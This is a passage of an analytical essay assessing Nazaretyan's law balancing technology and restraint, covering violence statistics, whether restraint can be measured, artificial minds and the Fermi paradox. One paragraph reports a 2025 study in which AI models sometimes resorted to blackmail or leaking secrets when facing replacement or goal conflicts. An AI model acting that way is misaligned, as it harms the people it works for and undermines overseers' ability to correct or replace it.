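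Korotayev (2008), in his *Book review* of Nazaretyan's *Anthropology of Violence*, called this story "rather hypothetical", but the case for it is weaker than that suggests. Damaged bones have misled researchers before. The anatomist Raymond Dart took broken fossils in South African caves as proof that early hominids were killers, until C. K. Brain showed that leopards and hyenas could account for much of the damage. Fear of ghosts leaves no fossils, and the earliest widely accepted burials are only about 100,000 years old. Lorenz's rule is also doubtful. Nazaretyan himself reported that lions kill one another more often than people do, relative to their numbers, and chimpanzees kill other chimpanzees without weapons. The law does not depend on the hominid story, but without it the evidence has to come from recorded history.

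### Counting the killings

If restraint has kept pace with technology, killing should not have increased along with the power to kill. To check this, Nazaretyan used the Bloodshed Ratio, the number of killings in a period divided by the size of the population. He counted deaths from war, political repression and everyday violence. For the years 2000 to 2010 he gave about 500,000 violent deaths a year among nearly seven billion people:

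500,000 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00007, or about 7 per 100,000 a year

He called this the lowest level in history. But the World Health Organization's *World Report on Violence and Health* (2002), which he cites, estimated 520,000 homicides and 310,000 war deaths for the year 2000, or almost 14 per 100,000 people, which is much higher than his figure. His half million is close to the United Nations' later estimate for homicides alone.

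The figures for whole centuries are rougher still. Nazaretyan divided the number of killings in a century by the sum of the world's population at its beginning, middle and end. For the twentieth century he had 100 to 120 million war deaths and a population total of 10.1 billion, or about 1 percent. For the nineteenth he had 35 million deaths and a total of 3 billion, also about 1 percent. So on his own numbers war did not become less deadly between the two centuries, though it is still remarkable that it did not become deadlier as weapons improved. In 2017 he cited Chinese historians who put the deaths from the Opium Wars and the Taiping rebellion alone at 60 to 100 million. Their estimates make the nineteenth century two or three times as bloody as the twentieth, so the trend depends heavily on the death toll in one country and is not secure.

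Nazaretyan thought most of the long decline had come from restraint of everyday violence, and he had better support for this claim. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the sociologist Norbert Elias argued that Europeans learned to control their impulses as states took over the use of force. Nazaretyan credited Elias with proving the decline in figures, but Elias worked largely from books of manners, and the homicide figures that supported his argument came decades later. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker reports that European homicide rates fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. For earlier periods, Nazaretyan relied on the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley, whose *War Before Civilization* (1996) suggests that tribal societies commonly lost around half a percent of their people to war each year. The anthropologist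 Brian Ferguson has objected that the prehistoric sites in Pinker's comparison are unusually violent, so the European homicide record remains the strongest part of the case.

The statistical objection concerns war. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb found no visible trend in the number of conflicts over the last 500 years. A few enormous wars account for most of the deaths, so the average for any period depends mainly on whether it includes one of them. In a later version, published as a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they find that conflicts with more than 50,000 deaths occur at random at a constant average rate, and they estimate that the true average death toll is about three times the recorded one. Because such wars are far apart, a few decades of peace are very weak evidence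 of a trend. Cirillo's section of *Forecasting* (2020) gives the example of the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who took the long British peace for a lasting change shortly before the deadliest century in history.

They admit that their data are no more exact than anyone else's. They point out that the fall in China's tax census after a rebellion, long used to estimate the number of dead, may partly reflect a shortage of surveyors and tax collectors. But their objection is only that the evidence is too weak to show a decline, and bad data weaken that evidence further.

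Nazaretyan listed a paper by Taleb in the references of his 2018 article but still wrote there that the ratio had been falling, though he thought things had worsened since 2011. The latest figures partly support this view. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, the world homicide rate fell from 5.9 per 100,000 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024. The Peace Research Institute Oslo gives 188,000 conflict deaths for 2024, or about 2.3 per 100,000. Adding the two rates gives a Bloodshed Ratio of about 7.4, close to the level Nazaretyan had called a record low. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted about 244,600 deaths in organised violence and eight conflicts between states, the most since its records began in 1946. If the homicide rate stayed level, the ratio rose to about 8. These sums may count some gang killings twice, but homicide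 has clearly fallen while war has increased.

That shift matters because the law is about survival, and the Bloodshed Ratio doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe. Nazaretyan argued that once people have adjusted to their weapons, the more destructive ones kill fewer people. Intercontinental missiles have killed nobody, the first atom bombs about 300,000 people, small arms tens of millions, and kitchen knives and other household objects more than all military weapons combined. But suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear missile war were 1 percent a year. There would be about an even chance of getting through the first 67 years without one, and the ratio would look excellent throughout. Nazaretyan went on to dismiss calls for nuclear disarmament as mostly counterproductive rhetoric, which Korotayev called "a very risky statement".

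### Can restraint be measured?

When a society collapses, Nazaretyan concludes that its restraint was too weak for its technology. If the collapse is the only evidence of weak restraint, the law is circular and no event could count against it. Testing it requires a measure of restraint that doesn't depend on what happened to the society.

In 2009 Nazaretyan proposed calculating R from at least three components: the complexity of social organisation, the amount of information in the culture, and the cognitive complexity of the average person. Researchers can in principle measure all three without knowing how a society ended, so the law need not be circular. But a society can score high on all three and still lack restraint. Germany had elaborate institutions, a rich literature and a well-educated population when it invaded Poland in 1939.

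Complexity also tends to rise with technology. In 2018, Peter Turchin and colleagues compared 414 past societies and found that their size, government, writing and infrastructure rose together so closely that a single scale captured about three-quarters of the variation. An R built from these measures would largely follow T, so the ratio between them would hardly change. Nazaretyan thought cognitive complexity was the component that changed fastest and did most to bring on crises, but measuring it requires living subjects, so researchers can't use Petrenko's tests on past societies such as the Assyrians.

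Even Sᵢ needs correcting, because Nazaretyan proposed to estimate it as the number of catastrophes relative to population, which would give the highest stability score to the society with the most disasters for its population. The fraction would have to be inverted.

Nazaretyan judged restraint from texts, art and the conduct of wars, already knowing how each case had ended. A fairer test would score many societies at a fixed date on particular limits, such as courts that replace feuds, rules for treating captives, and controls on hunting or felling trees. It would score their technology separately and then see which societies lasted another two centuries. If the balance predicted collapse no better than technology or climate alone, the law would have failed. Until someone does this, the law is a useful way of describing crises after they have happened. Panov says that it has so far held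 globally, but humanity's survival can't replace the test, because people could only observe a history in which humanity had survived.

### Artificial and mixed minds

Nazaretyan also applied the law to artificial minds, and it made him optimistic about them. In the 2013 article, he argued that people who fear a hostile artificial intelligence wrongly oppose the artificial to the natural and intelligence to morality.

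Nazaretyan said the human mind is already artificial. Culture shapes even an adult's simplest sensations and reflexes, and words can change whether something feels pleasant or unpleasant. Only the biological material and a few basic needs are natural, so joining the brain to machines should change less than futurists imagine. He even hoped it would make people less prone to conflict. The groups of neurons that produce fear and anger become easier to set off when they go unused for a long time, so people drift back into conflict. A mind with a partly artificial body might escape this cycle. By 2017 he was less confident and suspected that mixed human–machine minds might still need enemies.

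Nazaretyan based his argument about morality on the law. He argued that intelligence that outgrew its self-restraint has repeatedly destroyed those who had it, so the intelligence that exists today carries the memory of those disasters. He saw no reason for it to lose that memory when it moved into a new material. A powerful mind without matching restraint would not be viable, so he found the cinematic idea of a war between people and "cyborgs" implausible.

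The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A very intelligent system could devote itself to calculating the digits of pi. It might know the whole history of human catastrophes and use it only to predict what people will do, because knowing why others showed restraint would not motivate it to do the same. In 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen leading AI models in simulated companies and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Ability did not guarantee restraint in these tests, though they did not settle whether restraint grows with ability.

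Nazaretyan's reasoning fits minds that descend gradually from human ones better than minds that engineers build from scratch, because only the former have been through the selection he describes. Selection may also come too late to protect others. The law may ensure that an unbalanced mind eventually destroys itself, but it doesn't prevent that mind from destroying others first. By his own account, Upper Paleolithic hunters wiped out the mammoths before the crisis reached the hunters themselves.

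## The silence of the universe and the selection of civilizations

If power without restraint destroys its owners on Earth, it probably does so on other planets too, and Nazaretyan used this to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. In 2018 he raised the lack of visible civilizations as an objection to his own argument that intelligence could gain unlimited control. If minds can learn to control matter and energy on any scale, he wrote, the "cosmos should be full of powerful civilizations". He had already argued that physics sets no final limit on this control, so he looked for a limit in psychology.

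The puzzle is serious even if one rejects the claim about unlimited control. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, writes that a civilization would need between one million and 100 million years to spread across the Galaxy. Earth-like planets are on average nearly two billion years older than the Earth, so other civilizations have had ample time. Dimitrijević (2025), in *Where Are They?*, retells the physicist Frank Tipler's version, which uses probes that build copies of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 50 years to reach a star five light years away, and its descendants cross the Galaxy in about a million years. No known law of nature forbids such probes, though nobody can build one yet.

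### Many planets, few survivors

Nazaretyan's answer starts from the implementation principle, which holds that every possible event happens somewhere. Life on Earth could have collapsed or stalled at almost every great crisis, so by this principle life on some other planets must have done so. Nazaretyan thought that these planets were the great majority and that Earth was one of the few to have come this far. It now faces what he called a test of maturity. In the 1991 book he named the whole process universal natural selection. Civilizations whose restraint keeps up with their power go on to a cosmic stage of evolution, and the rest drop out.

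The principle holds only if there are enough attempts, just as a die will show a six sooner or later but not necessarily in three throws. In an infinite universe some civilization would succeed, though perhaps too far away for anyone here to see. Panov recalls that Nazaretyan's last works also considered a multiverse, but a success in another universe could not be observed from this one.

The word "selection" is misleading as well. In Darwin's theory, organisms vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of descendants, so a population becomes better adapted over generations. Civilizations that never meet do not compete, and they leave no offspring to inherit their restraint. Nazaretyan describes something closer to a sieve. Some biologists, including Ford Doolittle, accept survival alone as a kind of natural selection, but even then one civilization's success does not improve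 the next one's chances.

Nazaretyan was extrapolating from human history, where failed societies had neighbours who could take over the land, copy the customs of more stable societies or learn from the disaster. A planetary civilization that fails has nobody to replace it. Nazaretyan wrote that it would at least supply universal history with experience of dead-end strategies, but that experience would be useful only if another civilization knew about it.

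### Two readings of the silence

Nazaretyan drew two conclusions from the silence and often set them side by side. The strong one is that every civilization destroys itself. He suspected that the laws of psychology might turn out to be stricter than the laws of physics, although people assume that minds are flexible. In 2017 he compared this limit to a self-destruction programme built into the mind, and he accepted that Weinberg's side would then be right after all and physics alone would describe the future of the universe.

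In the weak reading, minds can in principle control themselves as well as they control matter, but very few, perhaps only one, manage it in time. Only this reading involves selection, because in the strong one no civilization passes. But even a single survivor with unlimited power should eventually become visible, so a defender must add that the survivor is very distant or does not exist yet. The 2018 article has an epigraph by Vazgen Garun that suggests the latter: no planet has so far produced an intelligence equal to its cosmic role.

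### Enemies and common causes

The strong reading depends on two claims Nazaretyan makes about the mind. The first is that groups hold together by having an enemy. Tribes, states, faiths and classes reduced violence among their own members by directing it at strangers, and the struggle gave people a purpose. When a faith or an empire grew large enough to absorb its enemies, it soon split into new camps. The second claim is that when the brain circuits for fear and anger go unused, they drive people back into conflict. Ritual, art, sport and computer games satisfy this drive for a while, but he thought people eventually get bored and want emotions that are "not for fun".

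The evidence on such substitutes does not favor his theory. In 1973 the anthropologist Richard Sipes compared ten warlike societies with ten peaceful ones. If sport drained off aggression, combative sports should have been more common in the peaceful societies. He found them in nine of the warlike societies and only two of the peaceful ones. The strong reading also requires every intelligent species to have a fatal weakness, but even if Nazaretyan was right about people, the circuits he described belong to animals on one planet. Intelligent creatures descended from solitary hunters, or from something like ants, might have quite different weaknesses.

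Nazaretyan did not think humanity was bound to fail. He believed that a common cause could replace a common enemy, and he cited experiments in social psychology. In the best-known such experiment, in 1954, Muzafer Sherif let two groups of boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma become hostile to each other. They grew friendlier when they had to work together on problems such as a blocked water supply. Nazaretyan's political example was the compromises that the nuclear powers reached in the 1960s, including a ban on tests in the atmosphere. He saw these as a new kind of coalition, in which states joined against an impersonal danger. But Sherif's staff had staged the boys' problems, and no one can do the same for states. The United States and the Soviet Union also remained enemies throughout, so their agreements show that enemies can cooperate, but not that a common cause can replace a common enemy.

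Nazaretyan proposed an international programme of cosmopolitan education. Clubs and public universities would teach megahistory, the history of weapons and restraint, and the possible futures of this century. Trainers would show ambitious politicians that they could win support by campaigning on humanity's shared future before their rivals did. He allowed about half a year to organize the programme. He also admitted that most people had never taken readily to such ideas and that they tend to miss their demons after a long peace.

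The programme fits badly with his own rule of surplus diversity. He wanted national, religious and class distinctions to fade while individuals became more varied, yet those distinctions carry many of the customs and institutions that a society in crisis might have to choose from. Conflict has also driven a good deal of space exploration. Shkurko (2024), in *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, points out that geopolitical conflict drove the Apollo programme and can supply the resources and steady purpose that such projects need. He thinks cooperation can supply them too, but a civilization that gave up its enemies might survive without ever travelling far from home.

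In 2003 Martin Rees put the odds that civilization would survive the century at 50:50, and Nazaretyan held the same view at the time. By 2017 Nazaretyan found this too optimistic because of the violence since 2011, worse political leadership and the spread of cheap destructive technology. He gave no new figure, and the 50:50 estimate was a judgment rather than a calculation.

### Could it happen only once?

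Nazaretyan argued separately that cosmic intelligence may be unique. He held that a living cell is too improbable to have arisen on many planets. It probably arose once, somewhere in the Galaxy, and meteorites then carried it to every suitable planet within about 215 million years, a process called panspermia. He thought that a cosmic intelligence, if one can form at all, would be as unique as the origin of life.

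The astronomy is doubtful. Nazaretyan's evidence was that the first signs of life on Earth are older than the oceans, but mineral grains from Australia point to liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest possible fossils Dimitrijević mentions date from 4.28 billion years ago. In 2003 the planetary scientist Jay Melosh calculated that probably no rock from an Earth-like planet in our Solar System has ever landed on an Earth-like planet around another star.

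The analogy fails even if the astronomy is right. On this account, life began once and spread everywhere. An intelligence that also arose only once would be everywhere too, unless it had only just appeared. Panspermia also makes the silence harder to explain, because it puts life on every suitable planet and so gives intelligence more places to develop.

### What the silence can measure

Suppose that M other civilizations have arisen within range of our telescopes. Each passes its crisis with probability q, and a survivor is visible from the Earth with probability v. The chance that a given civilization both survives and is visible is then qv. If their fates are independent, the chance that we see none of them is:

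(1 − qv)ᴹ

| Civilizations (M) | Chance of passing (q) | Chance a survivor is visible (v) | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

If ten thousand civilizations had arisen and every survivor were visible, the silence would be strong evidence that hardly any survive. With only ten civilizations, silence would be almost certain at the same low survival rate. If survivors are nearly invisible, half of all civilizations could survive and we would still see nothing. When qv is small, the result depends almost entirely on the number of survivors we should expect to see, which is the product of the survival rate q, the visibility of survivors v and the number of civilizations M. The silence is good evidence that this product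 is below about three, but not of which factor is small.

The table also shows a conflict in Nazaretyan's views. If ten other civilizations each had the even odds of survival that he once gave ours, and survivors were visible, silence would be very unlikely. He would have to say that humanity is far better placed than most, or that surviving this century is only a small part of what a civilization must do to last.

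The strong reading breaks the assumption of independence, because a universal law of psychology would set q to zero for every civilization at once. A person might give the strong reading a 1 percent chance and otherwise expect 10,000 civilizations, a pass rate of one in a thousand and visible survivors. After finding nobody, this person should be more than 99 percent sure of the strong reading. But silence is equally certain if the Galaxy has no other civilizations, so someone who began by thinking this ten times as likely as the strong reading should still think so afterwards.

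We can't reliably estimate q from the Earth's record, even though life here has come through four billion years of crises, because observers exist only on planets where life survived. They would find an unbroken record of survival whether one planet in two gets through such a history or one in a billion. Ćirković notes that natural catastrophes may therefore be more frequent than the Earth's history suggests, in which case we owe our survival to luck that may not last.

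The bias is weaker for recent dangers. Ćirković found it slightly comforting that people had lived with nuclear weapons for more than sixty years. This is reasonable, because if most civilizations perished within a decade or two of building the bomb, few people would be living eighty years after it. Our survival so far is evidence against rapid self-destruction, but only weak evidence against slower kinds.

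### Rival explanations

The astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky, a founder of the Soviet search for other civilizations, ended up close to the strong reading. According to Yuly Mentsin in НГ-Наука (2021), a Russian newspaper's science supplement, Shklovsky helped organize conferences on the search and later dismissed his early hopes as "adolescent optimism". In the 1970s he argued that intelligent life on Earth might be unique, which would make M small. Near the end of his life he suggested instead that intelligence is an evolutionary dead end, an overgrown organ like the fangs of a sabre-toothed tiger, which would make q small.

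In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson gave the name Great Filter to the one or more extremely improbable steps that must lie between dead matter and a civilization that spreads through space. Humanity may have a long future if these steps are behind us, for example at the origin of life, but probably not if they are ahead. Nazaretyan put the decisive step ahead, and his belief in panspermia made the outlook worse, because it ruled out the origin of life as the step that stops other planets. In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that artificial intelligence is the filter, because it may destroy civilizations before they settle a second planet.

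Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence needs no special explanation. Astronomers usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of planets that develop life. According to Dimitrijević, Drake and Carl Sagan estimated one million in our Galaxy. But multiplying single best guesses hides how uncertain they are. In a simplified example, Sandberg and his colleagues took 100 billion stars and nine factors of 0.1 each, which gives 100 civilizations and makes an empty Galaxy look impossible. If each factor may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 100, but the Galaxy is empty in about 21 percent of cases. Using the actual scientific uncertainties, they found a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

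Shkurko finds this kind of solitude hard to believe. For exactly one civilization to arise on some 10²² planets, the chance per planet would have to be very close to one in 10²². If it were much smaller, he argues, we would not exist either. He overlooks that only existing observers can ask the question. If space extends far beyond the part we can see, civilizations will arise somewhere no matter how rare they are, and each will find itself alone.

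Ćirković prefers explanations of the silence that rely on few independent causes, a condition he calls non-exclusivity, and he objects to self-destruction on that ground. Thousands of civilizations on unconnected planets would each have to destroy themselves, and a single exception could fill the Galaxy. A gamma-ray burst, by contrast, could set back life on many planets at once. If such bursts were the cause, other civilizations would be delayed rather than destroyed, and the silence would not be evidence that civilizations need restraint to survive.

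Nazaretyan could answer that the need to match restraint to power is a single cause that applies everywhere, but it does not follow that every civilization will fail to meet that need. Shkurko makes a similar point against L. A. L. da Silva, who in 2022 blamed the silence on a gap between technological and ethical development. Shkurko accepts that any one civilization might destroy itself, but says the only evidence that all of them must is the silence da Silva set out to explain. He also expects the danger to ease once a civilization has self-sufficient colonies, because one disaster could then no longer reach everyone.

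The searches are far from complete. In 1960 Frank Drake observed two stars over two weeks. In 2018 Jason Wright and colleagues compared the fraction of possible radio signals that astronomers had covered since then to the fraction of the world's oceans that would fill a hot tub. The SETI@home project, which analysed radio data on volunteers' home computers from 1999 to 2020, picked out about 12 billion blips. By 2025 its scientists had reduced them to about a hundred worth re-examining, and they announced no detection.

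Searches for huge structures are a better test of Nazaretyan's theory, since he expected successful civilizations to act on a cosmic scale. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues checked about five million stars for the waste heat of structures built to collect starlight. They found seven candidates, and other astronomers soon traced at least three of these to probable background galaxies. Ćirković adds that surveys of other galaxies have found none that a civilization has taken over.

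Some recent authors think that advanced civilizations may be inconspicuous. In 2025 the astrophysicist Robin Corbet proposed that technology levels off not far above ours, so that other civilizations are few and hard to notice. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, doubts that highly advanced minds need technology, because a being with boundless memory and senses would have no use for it.

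### Survivors that keep quiet

Panov used Nazaretyan's law to explain why civilizations might be hard to detect. To survive its crisis, a civilization must learn to curb aggression, limit consumption and put the planet before states and companies. Panov calls these restraints humanism in a wide sense, which covers laws and punishments as well as morals. He expects surviving civilizations to extend them to the rest of the cosmos, which he calls exo-humanism. He sees early signs of it on Earth. Engineers sterilize probes bound for Mars, and in 2003 NASA destroyed the Galileo spacecraft in Jupiter's atmosphere to keep it from carrying microbes to the moon Europa.

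Survivors would also have little energy to spare, because the crisis comes within decades of the first spaceflights, too soon for large-scale settlement of space. But they would want to communicate. Panov expects science to yield fewer discoveries over time, so civilizations would turn to one another's history and art for something new to learn. They would pass on what they received, including records of extinct civilizations, whose failures would then be useful to others. To save energy, they would send narrow beams to single stars, and anyone outside the beam would notice nothing. Astronomers sent a similar message from Arecibo in 1974, aimed at one star cluster 23,000 light years away.

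If Panov is right, the silence is much weaker evidence of failure (see the last row of the table). But nearly all survivors would have to be that quiet, so Ćirković's objection applies to restraint as well as to self-destruction. Panov allows for exceptions, such as close neighbours in a star cluster who make contact early and then build on an enormous scale. If half of 10,000 civilizations survived and just one survivor in a thousand were conspicuous, the chance of silence would be below 1 percent.

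These surviving civilizations also lack the cosmic power that Nazaretyan expected success to bring. Panov suggests that their quiet stage might be an incubator for more powerful civilizations. But the oldest ones could have had a head start of a billion years or more and should have left that stage by now.
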